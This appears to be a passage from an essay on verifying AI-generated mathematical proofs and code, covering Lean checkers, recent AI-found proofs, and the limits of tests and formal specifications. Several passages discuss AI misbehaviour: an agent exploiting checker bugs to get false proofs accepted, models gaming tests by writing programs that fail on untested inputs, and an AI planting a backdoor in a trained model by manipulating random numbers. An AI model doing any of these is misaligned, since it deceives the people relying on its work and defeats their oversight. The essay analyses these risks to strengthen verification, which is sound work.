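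Checking a statement usually takes an expert much less work than checking its proof, but not always. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

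The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The Lean community used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. People had to judge only a definition written without this proof in mind, while the programs checked the 17 million lines.

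### Is the checker sound?

A bug in the kernel could let it accept a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that people found very few such bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. People began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent attempt this without being told to, but an agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted would have a reason to try.

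Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that the usual foundations of set theory are consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does.

An invalid proof can also pass a checker without exploiting a bug, by adding its conclusion as an axiom. So Sutherland listed the axioms that the Riemann proof depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland and others also ran checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

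Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that had helped find the proof, so someone who suspected Claude of cheating would want other evidence. Dozens of people provided it by compiling the code themselves and getting the same exported proof, and third parties supplied checkers written in several programming languages. Few answers from an AI system will get this much attention, but most of the checking is automatic. Once people trust the checkers, checking another proof takes little more than computer time.

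### A proof that experts also understood

Two weeks earlier, a startup called Physical Superintelligence had announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns yes/no questions about long random strings of bits. The conjecture implies that on nearly all such strings, an ordinary computer can predict a quantum computer's answer without reading exponentially more bits than the quantum computer does. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had recently proved a special case then read the full proof and sent comments.

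When Aaronson (2026) announced the proof on his blog in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he had not yet understood it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because four experts had gone over it and understood it. The experts had also written an exposition for others to study.

These two reasons protect against different mistakes. Experts might overlook a gap in a long calculation that Lean would catch. Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the conjecture people had been trying to prove, but researchers who had worked on it for years would probably notice if the argument were about something else. Readers can also learn ideas from the proof and apply them to other problems, whereas a bare certificate only establishes that the answer is "yes".

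How readable a proof seems is poor evidence that it is right. A 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, announced by two mathematicians in 2019, turned out to be wrong. Aaronson had written in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", though he hadn't yet studied it carefully.

A correct proof can also be hard for experts to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that nobody seemed to have understood it yet, and that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. An evaluator who approved only explanations that people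 could follow would have preferred the wrong proof from 2019.

### Tests are a partial check on programs

Most code comes without a formal proof, so programmers test it by running it on examples. A failed test shows that the program has a bug, but passing shows only that it works on that example.

Tests are more likely to catch a failure that affects many inputs. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of exposing it. If it contains a backdoor that opens only for one secret 64-bit number, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. Tests are therefore much better at catching ordinary mistakes than sabotage. A model trained to pass the tests can also write programs that fail on everything the tests leave out, as happened with some of the programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

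Running a program may be dangerous because it could break out of its test environment. Leike asks whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the evaluator can't run it. He thinks rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He gives an example of a flaw that evaluators wouldn't know to look for. An AI system that writes training code could plant a backdoor in the trained model just by manipulating the random numbers used in training.

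A formal proof can cover every input, but only for a property that somebody has stated. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Together, these conditions capture what most people mean by sorting, though they don't limit how long the program may take.

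"This program has no backdoor" is much harder to state. A developer can require that the login page never admit anyone without a valid password, and a machine can check a proof of that. But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who gets in through the password-reset page, unless the developer thought to include that too. Proving such rules is still worthwhile because each one prevents some attacks, but it only makes checkable the narrower claim that the program has no backdoor of the kinds the rules cover.

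### Questions without an exact statement

A machine can check an explanation completely only if the question has a formal statement that people accept, and everything the answer depends on is in that statement or can be derived from it. Questions in mathematics usually meet both conditions, as do some questions about programs, circuits and schedules. For most other questions, a machine can check only part of the explanation.

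| Question | What a machine can check | What is left to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement is right |
| Does this program sort every list? | A proof that covers all lists | Whether "sort" includes everything they need |
| Will this company miss a debt payment? | The arithmetic, and figures that match the accounts | How well the past predicts the future |
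| Is this AI model safe to release? | Test results and logs | Whether the tests resemble real use, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Is this contract fair? | Whether it contains certain clauses | What fairness requires |

A forecast such as "The company will miss a payment by 31 December" can be stated exactly, but today's facts don't settle it. A formal argument could show that a missed payment follows from certain assumptions about sales and interest rates, but people would still have to judge those assumptions, which is most of the work of forecasting.

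Safety judgements often include forecasts, because they concern situations that haven't happened yet. Baig and colleagues note that much safety research tries to anticipate the risks of future AI systems and has no established truth to check its results against. Such judgements also depend on words like "safe", which different people would define differently. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree on questions of value. A machine can add up the scores for importance and novelty once somebody has chosen the weights, but it can't prove that the weights are right.

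The part of an argument that a machine can check may be the part that least needs checking. Suppose a model argues that a system is safe because it has two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time, so both will fail together only once in 10,000 times. Lean could verify this calculation, which assumes that the failures are independent. But if whatever defeats one safeguard usually defeats the other, the real figure could be close to 1 in 100.
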